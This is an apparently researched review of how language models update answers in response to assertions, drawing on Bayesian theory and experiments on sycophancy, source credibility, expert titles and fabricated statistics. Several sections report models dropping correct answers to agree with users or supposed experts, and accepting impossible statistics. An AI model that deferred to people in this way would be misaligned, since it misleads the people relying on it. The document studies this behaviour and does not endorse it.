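| A confident denial, from a speaker who is certain twice as often when right | 16 | 0.36 |
| A confident denial, from a speaker who sounds certain regardless | 8 | 0.53 |
| The same speaker denying p twice | 8.4 | 0.52 |
| The same speaker denying p again after checking | 15.2 | 0.37 |
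| Two independent speakers denying p | 64 | 0.12 |

A Bayesian agent can also recover its old belief after a retraction, which AGM contraction cannot do. If the speaker admits to having denied p as a joke, the agent now has both the denial and the admission as evidence. If the speaker was equally likely to make that joke whether or not p was true, the two together have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the credence in p returns to 0.9. This works because the agent treated the denial only as something the speaker said.

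### Jeffrey conditioning

Bayes' rule requires the agent to become certain of its evidence, if only of the fact that somebody said something. Sometimes even that is unclear, as when a recording is noisy or a scanned page is smudged. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. If experience changes the agent's credence in e to a new value P′(e), its credence in any other claim p becomes a weighted average:

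P′(p) = P(p | e) · P′(e) + P(p | ¬e) · (1 − P′(e))

Suppose the agent hears the earlier speaker, who always either affirms or denies p, over a bad telephone line. It ends up 70% sure that the speaker denied p. A clear denial would have lowered its credence in p from 0.9 to 0.53, and a clear affirmation would have raised it to 0.98. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.7 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 0.66. When P′(e) is 1, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Jeffrey's rule assumes that the experience changes only how likely e is, not what e would show about p.

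The rule takes P′(e) as given, so it is easy to misuse. If a speaker says "I'm 70% sure that p is false", an agent might set its own credence in p to 0.3 and adjust its other credences to fit. This ignores the agent's earlier credence of 0.9 and amounts to applying the Success postulate to a probability. It also makes the agent's final credence in p depend only on the last report, so setting it to 0.3 and then 0.6 leaves it at 0.6, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.3. If the agent instead converts each report into a likelihood ratio, independent reports give the same result in any order.

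### Objections to using these standards for language models

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, 2024) question whether anyone can say what a language model ought to believe after receiving a new fact. They discuss model editing, in which researchers change a network's weights so that it gives a new answer, but several of their objections apply equally to statements in a prompt.

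The right response to evidence depends on background beliefs, and nobody knows what a given model's background beliefs are. Hase et al. illustrate this with the raven paradox. Seeing a green apple is some evidence that all ravens are black, because it rules out one more object that could have been a raven of another color. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unobserved objects the agent thinks there are. The apple settles the question if it was the last one, but is almost no evidence if billions remain. Testimony raises the same difficulty. A model whose credence in p drops from 0.9 to 0.3 after one denial may be gullible, or it may assume that the speaker is 21 times as likely to deny p when p is false as when p is true.

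Hase and colleagues suggest looking for the background beliefs by prompting the model or probing its activations. Experimenters can also supply them, as Shapira's team did by stating the source's track record in the prompt. Some patterns of belief change are irrational whatever the background beliefs are. A rational agent's present credence must equal the average of the credences it could end up with, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. In the example, the speaker denies p with probability 0.17, which leads to a credence of 0.53, and affirms it with probability 0.83, which leads to 0.98. The weighted average is about 0.9, the same as the starting credence. A model that lowered its credence in p after both a denial and an affirmation would break this rule whatever it assumed about the speaker. Such tests can show that a model is incoherent, but passing them doesn't show that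 its assumptions are sensible.

Another objection is that some statements leave many possibilities open. If a model is told that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have tried to rank such possibilities by how closely they resemble the actual world, but they haven't agreed on a method, so researchers have no correct answer by which to judge the model's answer. Ordinary corrections raise the same problem. A statement that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the new home is.

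AGM's founders thought there was probably no best way to revise beliefs, as Freund and Lehmann point out, and offered constraints instead. Researchers can test whether a language model meets those constraints. For example, a model told that Obama and Trudeau share a nationality should give them at least one in common, whatever else it concludes. If it still calls Obama only American and Trudeau only Canadian, it has not accepted the statement. But this test is lenient. The AGM postulates even permit an agent to discard every previous belief whenever a new statement contradicts one of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Theorists have added postulates to rule that out by protecting beliefs unrelated to the new statement.

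Hase's group also object that the new fact is usually presented without context. A typical edit pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source, supporting evidence or earlier conversation. People use all of these to decide what a sentence means and whether to believe it. The tests also don't specify whether the model should defer to the statement or resist it. The right response depends on the setting, because developers want a model to accept their corrections but to doubt some of what users tell it.

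This objection is the easiest to meet in a prompt, because a prompt can include a source, a reason and a history. An experimenter who includes them can say in advance how the answer should change when the source becomes less reliable or the evidence weaker. The objection still holds for a bare assertion from an unidentified user, so a test that uses one can measure how far the model moves but not whether it moves too far.

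The hardest objection is that a language model may have no beliefs to revise and may only be playing whichever speaker the context suggests, as in the role-play account. Hase and colleagues say that if a model's answers are inconsistent, it may be bad at keeping beliefs consistent, or it may be modeling several authors who disagree. They add that post-training pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers, which may give an assistant something closer to a single set of beliefs. They also say that nobody knows how far this goes. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by keeping the model in the same role for every question.

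Another reply is that incoherent probabilities can harm people who rely on them to place bets or choose treatments, whether or not the model believes anything. Hase and colleagues give the usual argument for Bayesian standards, that agents who follow them can systematically do better in games of prediction, such as betting on future events. They keep the Bayesian standard in their own work. They edited models trained on an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct probabilities exactly, and the edited models' probabilities consistently diverged from the correct ones.

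## Experiments with a single assertion: when a statement overturns a model's answer

A single sentence can often change a language model's top answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. The sentence named a wrong answer of the right type, such as a director who hadn't made the film, and gave no source or reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, DeepSeek V3 96.0% and Llama 4 Maverick 84.7%. Jeripity Venkata doesn't report whether any of the models reasoned before answering.

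These figures overstate how much knowledge the sentences overturned. Without the sentences, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another. But even when a variant of the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Claude did so on 93.2%.

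None of the sentences contained a word like "definitely", so a model can change its answer even when the speaker doesn't express confidence. But every sentence was false, so the experiment can't show whether the models would treat a true assertion differently.

### Users, documents and what the model already knows

Li and colleagues compared true and false assertions on 27 models. These were two versions of GPT-4o, eight of Llama 3 and 3.1, and 17 of Qwen3, counting its thinking and non-thinking modes separately. The questions came from two datasets. CommonsenseQA has 1,221 questions about everyday life with five options each, and GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, here with four options each.

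Each question appeared in 13 variants. One contained no assertion, and four contained a single assertion from a user or a document, naming either the right answer or a wrong one. The other eight contained one assertion from each source, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. The assertions were mildly worded, such as "The answer is department store, I assume" for a user and "The answer is department store, documents say" for a document.

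To separate the influences, Li's team fitted a logistic regression, which models the log odds of a correct answer as a sum of contributions:

ln [ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + β_P·P + U·(δ_U + β_U·U⁺) + D·(δ_D + β_D·D⁺)

Here p is the probability that the model answers correctly, and P is 1 if it answered the bare question correctly and 0 if it didn't. U is 1 if the prompt contains a user's assertion, and U⁺ is 1 if that assertion is right. D and D⁺ are the equivalents for documents. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change. For GPT-4o on CommonsenseQA, having answered the bare question correctly multiplied the odds by 70, a correct assertion from a user multiplied them by 7.9, and one from a document by 10.5.

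Dividing the user's odds ratio by the document's gives 0.75 for GPT-4o. A ratio below 1 means that the document had more influence, which was the case in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The average ratio was 0.895, so the preference for documents was usually small, but ratios ranged from 0.43 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode to 1.55 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which favored users.

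The ratio doesn't cover false assertions, because it combines δ and β, which together give the effect of a correct assertion. In a separate measurement on CommonsenseQA, a false assertion from a document shifted the distribution of answers by 5.65 bits on average, compared with 4.45 bits for one from a user. When both sources made the same false claim, the shift was 5.84 bits, only 0.19 bits more than with the document alone.

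An assertion's position mattered more than its source. Li's team calculated each source's share of the total influence by dividing its odds ratio by the sum of all three sources' odds ratios. On CommonsenseQA, when the user's assertion came last, just before the question, the median share was 29.1% for users and 21.7% for documents. When the document came last, the median share was 19.9% for users and 35.8% for documents. The difference between sources nearly disappeared when the assertion restated the substance of the question instead of only naming an answer.

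Most of the models were poor at telling true assertions from false ones. When their first answer was wrong, they adopted a correct assertion at mean rates of 0.78 to 0.90, depending on the dataset and source. When their first answer was right, they kept it against a false assertion at mean rates of only 0.31 to 0.41. These two rates would add up to 1 for a model that accepted true and false assertions equally often and otherwise repeated its first answer. The reported means add up to about 1.1 to 1.3, so whether an assertion was true made only a small difference to whether the models accepted it.

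Shapira and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models. In half of the questions they used for this comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus looks far less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to endorse what a user seems to believe. But when a source described as trustworthy took the same positions, Opus adopted them only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so Opus also missed many corrections. Instructions against deferring to users lowered the adoption rates for both users and trustworthy sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the four frontier models. A model may therefore get a low sycophancy score because it rarely changes its answer, whoever makes the claim.

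### Post-training, reasoning and corrective finetuning

Post-training reduced the influence of users relative to documents in the models Li and colleagues tested, with the average ratio falling from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. Averaged over both families, the rate at which models kept a correct answer when given a false assertion rose from 0.16 to 0.42 in mathematics but only from 0.34 to 0.35 in commonsense questions. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to check calculations. The rate at which models accepted correct assertions in mathematics also fell, from 0.83 to 0.77.

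Reasoning before answering had a similarly uneven effect. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the bare mathematics problems rose from 50% to 95%, and a correct user assertion multiplied its odds of answering correctly by 3.3 instead of 15.6. On commonsense questions, its accuracy barely changed, from 82% to 84%, and the document's odds ratio rose from 17.1 to 22.5. Reasoning seems to make a model depend less on assertions mainly when the model can work out the answer itself.

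A model's reasoning can also lead it to adopt a user's mistake. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason before answering questions about images, such as clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. They kept only questions the model had answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer. On the mathematical questions, replacing the faulty reasoning with the model's own reasoning from before the assertion corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers. This shows that the final answer depends on the reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning protects against false claims, because the earlier reasoning had already led to the right answer.

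Li's team tried to improve discrimination through finetuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. They finetuned two small models, Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode and Llama 3 8B Instruct, on questions from the training portions of the same datasets. They trained one version of each model on bare questions only, and another on a mixture in which 70% of the examples contained true or false assertions.

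| Model and finetuning | Accuracy with no assertion | Accuracy with false assertions | Keeps a correct answer | Adopts a correct assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 66.1% | 10.7% | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B, bare questions | 76.1% | 21.4% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixture | 74.6% | 51.7% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 54.1% | 16.1% | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, bare questions | 64.0% | 27.3% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
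| Llama 3 8B, mixture | 63.5% | 44.3% | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The mixture made both models much harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. For Qwen3-8B, the sum of the two rates rose from 1.10 to 1.32, so discrimination improved, but by less than the rise in resistance alone suggests. Training on bare questions produced part of that gain, bringing the sum to 1.19. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by at most about two percentage points. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the skill would carry over to other subjects or to longer and less uniform claims.

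### Whether a confident tone adds anything

The early evidence on confident wording is mixed. Du and colleagues put "Definitely" in front of a sentence to make it emphatic, as in "Definitely, the capital of Slovenia is Oz". This raised persuasion scores mainly on yes-or-no questions, and most in the Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Since "Definitely" may itself make "Yes" more likely, the result is weak evidence that emphasis makes a claim more believable.

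Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that expressing certainty in a prompt could even lower accuracy. They placed one of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", after a trivia question and let the model complete the sentence, so the prompt itself asserted no answer. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases that expressed uncertainty and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. "We realize it's" lowered its accuracy on questions about capital cities to 14%, while many other phrases gave perfect scores. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap on one of the four datasets, with 82.2% accuracy after hedges and 79.3% after phrases that stressed certainty.

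Zhou's team looked for an explanation in a popular collection of training text. On question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers, and expressions of certainty in questions. A model that imitates this pattern might give better answers after "I think it's" without assessing anyone's confidence. The experiment therefore measures how a phrase affects the model's recall, and doesn't show that confident users are less persuasive.

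*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested seven models on 2,000 true statements, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. The user told the model either "I know that this statement is factually correct" or "I know that this statement is factually incorrect". In a neutral version, the user claimed not to know. Each model gave a brief explanation, then agreed or disagreed and stated its confidence.

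Most of the models shifted their verdicts towards the user's claim. The accuracy of o3-mini rose by more than 35% when the user called the true statement correct and fell by nearly 30% when the user called it incorrect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, and was more accurate after either claim than in the neutral version. A confident claim from a user can therefore change a model's verdict. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the confidence, because no version had the user make the same claim tentatively.

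Newer experiments vary how certain the user sounds. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) added remarks with low, medium or high certainty to questions on which people disagree, such as who was at fault in a personal conflict. Its score is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio comparing how often a model gives a verdict when the user leans towards it with how often it does so when the user leans against it. For plain statements about personal conflicts, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.54 at low certainty (a ratio of about 3.5), 0.68 at medium (about 4.8) and 0.70 at high (about 5.0).

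Imperatives had the strongest and most consistent effect across the six models, and their effect grew at each level of certainty. Questions usually had a much weaker effect. This suggests that some of the models were treating the imperatives as something like instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the user's view on debate questions when users sounded certain, with a score of −0.35. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. The questions put to the models also had no agreed answers, so a model could move towards the user's view without moving away from the truth.

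On questions with correct answers, Islam and colleagues found that expressed conviction was far less effective than a bare statement. They compared five ways of asserting the same wrong answer, and these are the average rates at which the models adopted it from a single message:

| How the user presented the wrong answer | Average rate of adoption |
|---|---|
| Bare statement | 57.9% |
| Claim of authority | 45.1% |
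| Appeal to what other people think | 39.8% |
| Stated as the user's belief | 30.2% |
| Stated with conviction | 24.0% |

The models were Grok 4.2 Reasoning, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all reasoned before answering. When the researchers reworded the messages, the bare statement remained the most effective, but the order of the weakest forms changed. The results therefore don't establish that expressing conviction is less persuasive than a simple "I believe".

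One possible explanation is that a bare statement looks like a fact supplied with the question, while "I'm sure" marks the claim as somebody's opinion. Neither experiment gives the model information about whether speakers sound certain more often when they are right, so neither can show which response is rational by Bayes' rule. Future tests could use matched wording, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) does. Its prompts include a professor who "said" or "insisted" that an answer was right, and a control that only mentions one of the options.

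### Which answers resist

A model should be harder to sway when it starts out more confident, because an assertion has to overcome a larger margin. Most of the models in AssertBench fit this expectation. o3-mini's average stated confidence in the neutral version was about 89% for statements on which its verdict stayed the same whatever the user claimed, and 71% for those on which its verdict changed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the gap was only three points, and GPT-4o mini was slightly more confident about the statements on which its verdict changed.

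Another of Lee and Chowdhary's results seems to suggest the opposite. Most of the models were more consistent on statements they had judged wrongly in the neutral version, which the researchers compare to overconfidence in people who know little. But the test contained only true statements, so a wrong judgment always meant calling a statement false. To stay consistent on those statements, a model had to resist a user who said they were correct, while on the others it had to resist a user who said they were incorrect. The difference in consistency may come from the kind of claim the model had to resist rather than from its ignorance. The measure also counts a model as consistent if it gives both users the same verdict but gives a different one in the neutral version.

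The pattern is clearer for familiarity with the subject. Du and colleagues found that the difference in susceptibility between real and invented entities generally grew with model size. Jeripity Venkata measured familiarity by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. When the false sentence came just before the question, familiarity made little difference except in Llama 4 Maverick. It mattered more when the model had answered in an earlier turn and a user then presented the false sentence as coming from a new source.

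| Share of answers matching the false sentence | Before any answer, all subjects | After the model's own answer, least-viewed third | After the model's own answer, most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

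In a regression, each 2.7-fold increase in page views reduced the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40%, depending on the model, though the result for Gemini did not hold when evasive answers were treated differently. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the prompt merely stated its earlier answer, but 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. The second version also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may partly explain the lower rate.

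Page views may be a poor guide to how strongly a model resists contradicting text about facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which a fact's changeability predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. Contradicting text was less persuasive about changeable or disputed facts than about stable ones. This is surprising, since changeable facts are the ones a model most needs to update. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. But those questions were mostly about fixed facts, such as who directed a film, and the edits may have concerned other facts about the subject.

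The plausibility of a claim also matters, though models sometimes accept very unlikely claims. Jeripity Venkata chose the false answers at random from names of the right type, so a few were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama rejected some of these, but the other models accepted nearly everything in the simplest setup. When researchers supply a whole passage, its coherence may also matter. Jeripity Venkata contrasts two earlier experiments on this point. Longpre and colleagues replaced names within existing passages, and models kept their old answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues gave models fluent, specially written passages, which the models followed about 96% of the time.

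In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the plausibility of a passage while holding the question fixed. They told models to answer from their own knowledge and gave them a passage that either supported or contradicted what they already believed. The models had to write an explanation before choosing from four options. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. Many of the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that changed its answer had not necessarily accepted something false.

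### Whether following the passage is the correct reading of the task

A prompt that contains a statement followed by a question resembles a reading exercise. A pupil given a passage saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital, without believing it. On this view, the near-total agreement in Jeripity Venkata's first experiment shows that the models understood the task, not that they were gullible.

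Jeripity Venkata tested this by changing the instructions for 100 of the questions. All five models followed the false sentence every time when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%. The false sentence was still in the prompt, so these three models had evidently kept the knowledge to reject it. Their earlier answers are therefore poor evidence that they had come to believe it.

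However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of changing the task from the effect of changing the evidence. The warning about errors was also evidence that the document was less reliable, which would be a reason to discount it even if the task had stayed the same. A cleaner test would be to ask the models for the true answer without commenting on the document.

The objection also doesn't explain every model's behavior. Under the same instruction to use their own knowledge, Llama still followed the false sentence 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, to completely ignore any statements from users or documents, but the share of correct answers it kept against false assertions rose only from 45% to 57%. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the plausible passages led GPT-5.2 away from its own answers even though it had been told to rely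 on its own knowledge.

The objection is weaker still for tests in which a user states an opinion and asks for the model's judgment. AssertBench supplied no passage to interpret, and asked whether the model agreed with the user and how likely its answer was to be factually accurate. The models Shapira tested still moved towards false claims when told that only factual correctness would affect their score. In the multi-turn conversations tested in *FIGS* (2026), however, an instruction to prioritize accuracy cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failures from 27.4% to 3.1%.

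Models also make the opposite mistake, relying on their own knowledge when the task calls for the passage. When Sun's team told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its beliefs with an implausible claim than when the passage supported them. Contradictions had little effect when the task was only to copy out the sentence containing the answer. In another test, GPT-4o had to judge whether a response matched the reference answer that people can treat a toothache at home. The response matched, but it repeated the supplied passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

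## Experiments on who is speaking and how good the evidence is

In most experiments with a single assertion, the claim comes from an unidentified user or document, without supporting evidence. Others vary the source's track record, its title or the evidence for the claim.

On the Bayesian account of testimony, a credential should carry weight according to how well it predicts being right. Many credentials do predict that, so a model can be justified in shifting towards an expert. It errs if it follows a credential that predicts nothing, or follows a good one further than it warrants. The model's answer changes in all these cases, so experimenters can separate justified trust from deference to appearance only through the design of the experiment. They can state the source's record in the prompt, which roughly fixes how much weight the source deserves. They can also make the evidence worse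 while keeping it looking good, or compare the model's probabilities with what later proved true. Merely adding the word "expert" to a prompt measures the effect of the title but doesn't show whether the effect is too large.

### Stated track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which two observers disagree, for example about where something is. Seven of one observer's eight earlier reports had proved correct, but only four of the other's eight. The researchers asked which version of events the model favored, then exchanged the two records and asked again. If the observers support versions A and B, the effect of the record is

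P(model picks B | B's observer has the better record) − P(model picks B | A's observer has the better record)

In separate requests, they asked which observer had the better record. These are results for six of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios:

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of a second independent observation | Effect of mentioning a report first |
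|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 42.3 points | −0.2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 20.0 | −8.2 |

All six models could identify the more reliable observer, but this hardly affected some models' choices. Zhang and colleagues don't call either choice correct, because the scenarios don't establish what happened. Bayes' rule still gives a rough guide. A source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. A listener should side with the better source unless other evidence favors the other version by more than seven to one, or about four to one after allowing for the small sample. By that standard, the models with effects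 near zero gave too little weight to the observers' track records. But the Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran on their providers' default settings, so the differences may partly reflect how the models were run.

Changes to the prompt partly reversed the neglect. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of the record in Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points across all 500 scenarios. Arranging the same facts in a structured list added nothing, but a general rule for weighing evidence brought the effect to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

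A good record in one subject may be weak evidence of reliability in another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far models extend trust from one subject to another. In an invented village, two people forecast the river's level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. One of them then explained a local event, such as a recurring fever, by either a natural cause (goat pens) or a spiritual one (spirits of the burial ground), and the model rated the explanation from 0 to 100.

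In five of the six models, a natural explanation scored 18 to 30 points higher when it came from the better forecaster, while a spiritual explanation scored at most 6 points higher. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, used the forecasters' record for new river forecasts but hardly at all for anything else. Ratings of spiritual explanations also started near zero, which made them harder for a good record to raise, so Guan ran a version in which the model played a villager in a world where spirits exist. Their starting ratings rose to between 26 and 63. In Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, a better record still added 25 to 27 points for natural explanations and only 5 to 9 for spiritual ones. The gap disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B, so the low starting ratings may explain that model's earlier result.

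Guan never reveals the true causes, so the experiment measures how far the models extend trust from one subject to another, but not how far they should. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of being right about goat pens or spirits, so the models may have trusted the claims about goat pens too much rather than the claims about spirits too little.

### Independent and repeated reports

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models discount reports that share an origin. They kept the number of messages and messengers fixed and varied only whether the messages came from one original observation or two. Two observations should count for more than one, and they did in all six models in the table. Repeating a single message should have almost no effect, but it changed Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points, and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the opposite direction.

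These weights depend on what else is in the prompt. In another set of scenarios, which varied the sources' records and the quality of their evidence at the same time, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. The sources' records alone moved them by 94 points, which left little room for other factors to have an effect.

Qwen3.5-27B favored the last report in the text by 44 points, even though the order of the reports carried no information. GPT-6 Sol ignored that order and relied on when the events happened, which shifted its choices by 99.8 points. When the researchers added a trusted record of the final state, all six models in the table answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. The models differed mainly in how they weighed inconclusive evidence.

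### Titles and roles

A job title is harder to weigh than a track record, because the prompt doesn't include how often people with that title are right. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After the model answered, another assistant gave the opposite answer without a reason. The prompt described it either as another assistant or as one that specialized in the subject. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant had no stated specialty and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist.

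| Model | Effect of the title on reversals | Effect of the title on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +6.9 points | −5.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 (uncertain) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 (uncertain) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

In a stricter test, both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument and only the description of the source differed. The title still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average increase was 2.0 points in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8.

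Tang and Lin also work out when reconsidering pays. Suppose that a share *a* of a model's first answers is correct, and that it reverses correct answers with probability *h* and wrong ones with probability *b*. With only two options, reversing a wrong answer always corrects it, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·b − a·h

This is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts out 90% correct must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one. In the test with arguments, GPT-4o mini started at 91.8%, which requires a ratio above 11. It reversed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones, a ratio of only 2.5, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. In the main experiment, specialist disagreement lowered the five models' accuracy by between 1.9 and 16.1 points.

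The design isolates the effect of the title, but these losses don't show that the models trusted experts too much. The second assistant always contradicted the model, so when 90% of the first answers were right, the supposed specialist was wrong 90% of the time. By contrast, if a model and a real expert are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, they disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, and each is right in half of those cases. A model that expected a real expert would therefore have good reason to reverse its answer more often than was useful in this experiment.

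Changing the stated reliability of the specialist is more informative. When Tang and Lin added that the specialist might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. Adding a track record raised the rate in all five models they tested this way, but the increase was statistically significant in only two. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if the models' trust were justified. Shapira and colleagues found that models responded to track records in the expected direction too.

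Guan tested whether a speaker's credibility depends on how well their title suits the claim. The models rated obscure New Age statements that the prompt attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people in 24 countries had found such statements more credible from a scientist, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale in the sample Guan used. The models rated the statements as more credible from the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format, and about equally credible from both speakers in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models favored the physicist in ten of the twelve combinations. Both versions were meaningless, so the models were responding to how well the vocabulary fitted the speaker, not to any expertise about the content. However, Guan used only two statements of each kind.

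The models also treated ignorance differently in religion and science. Guan gave them survey answers from real people who held a belief without knowing how it worked, and had the models answer as those people. A trusted expert then called the mechanism "a mystery". The real people's confidence had fallen by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. The models' confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but changed by no more than 0.25 for religious ones. Because the models were playing other people, this is better evidence of how they expect believers to react than of how they weigh testimony themselves.

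### Fabricated statistics

Readers can check a statistic without knowing who reported it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace message threads in which four sources estimated a figure, then asked six models for their own estimates. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OLMo 3.1 Think. One source, an analyst, gave either a number alone or a number with a sensible description of a method. The description came with valid statistics, impossible ones or none.

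One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% for customer retention, from a sample of 2,400. The standard formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 1.7 percentage points. The interval should be about 3.5 points wide, which is about 58 times as wide as the one reported.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

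which is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method raised this influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. The models weren't impressed by everything technical, since jargon that didn't suit the task added almost nothing.

The researchers conclude that the models could spot such fabrications but failed to use the skill when combining sources. Their results support this for some subjects better than others:

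| Subject | What was impossible | Models name the flaw when reviewing the claim alone | Reasoning questions the figure in the thread (five models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | Interval too narrow for the sample | 95–100% | 12–29% |
| Advertising returns | p-value lower than the test can produce | 0–23% | 1–5% |
| Disease prevalence | Correlation too high for such data | 20–97% | 1–6% |

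In advertising, the models mostly missed the flaw even when asked to review the statistics, so they may have accepted it in the thread because they didn't recognize it. In customer retention, nearly all of them could see the flaw, and some discounted the flawed statistics. The analyst accounted for 44% of the four sources' total influence on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when giving only a method, 66% when giving valid statistics, and 44% when giving impossible ones. GPT-5.4 showed almost the same pattern. The disease prevalence results best support the researchers' conclusion. Five of the models named the flaw at least 75% of the time when they saw the claim alone, yet in the thread the analyst had slightly more influence with the impossible figure than with the valid one.

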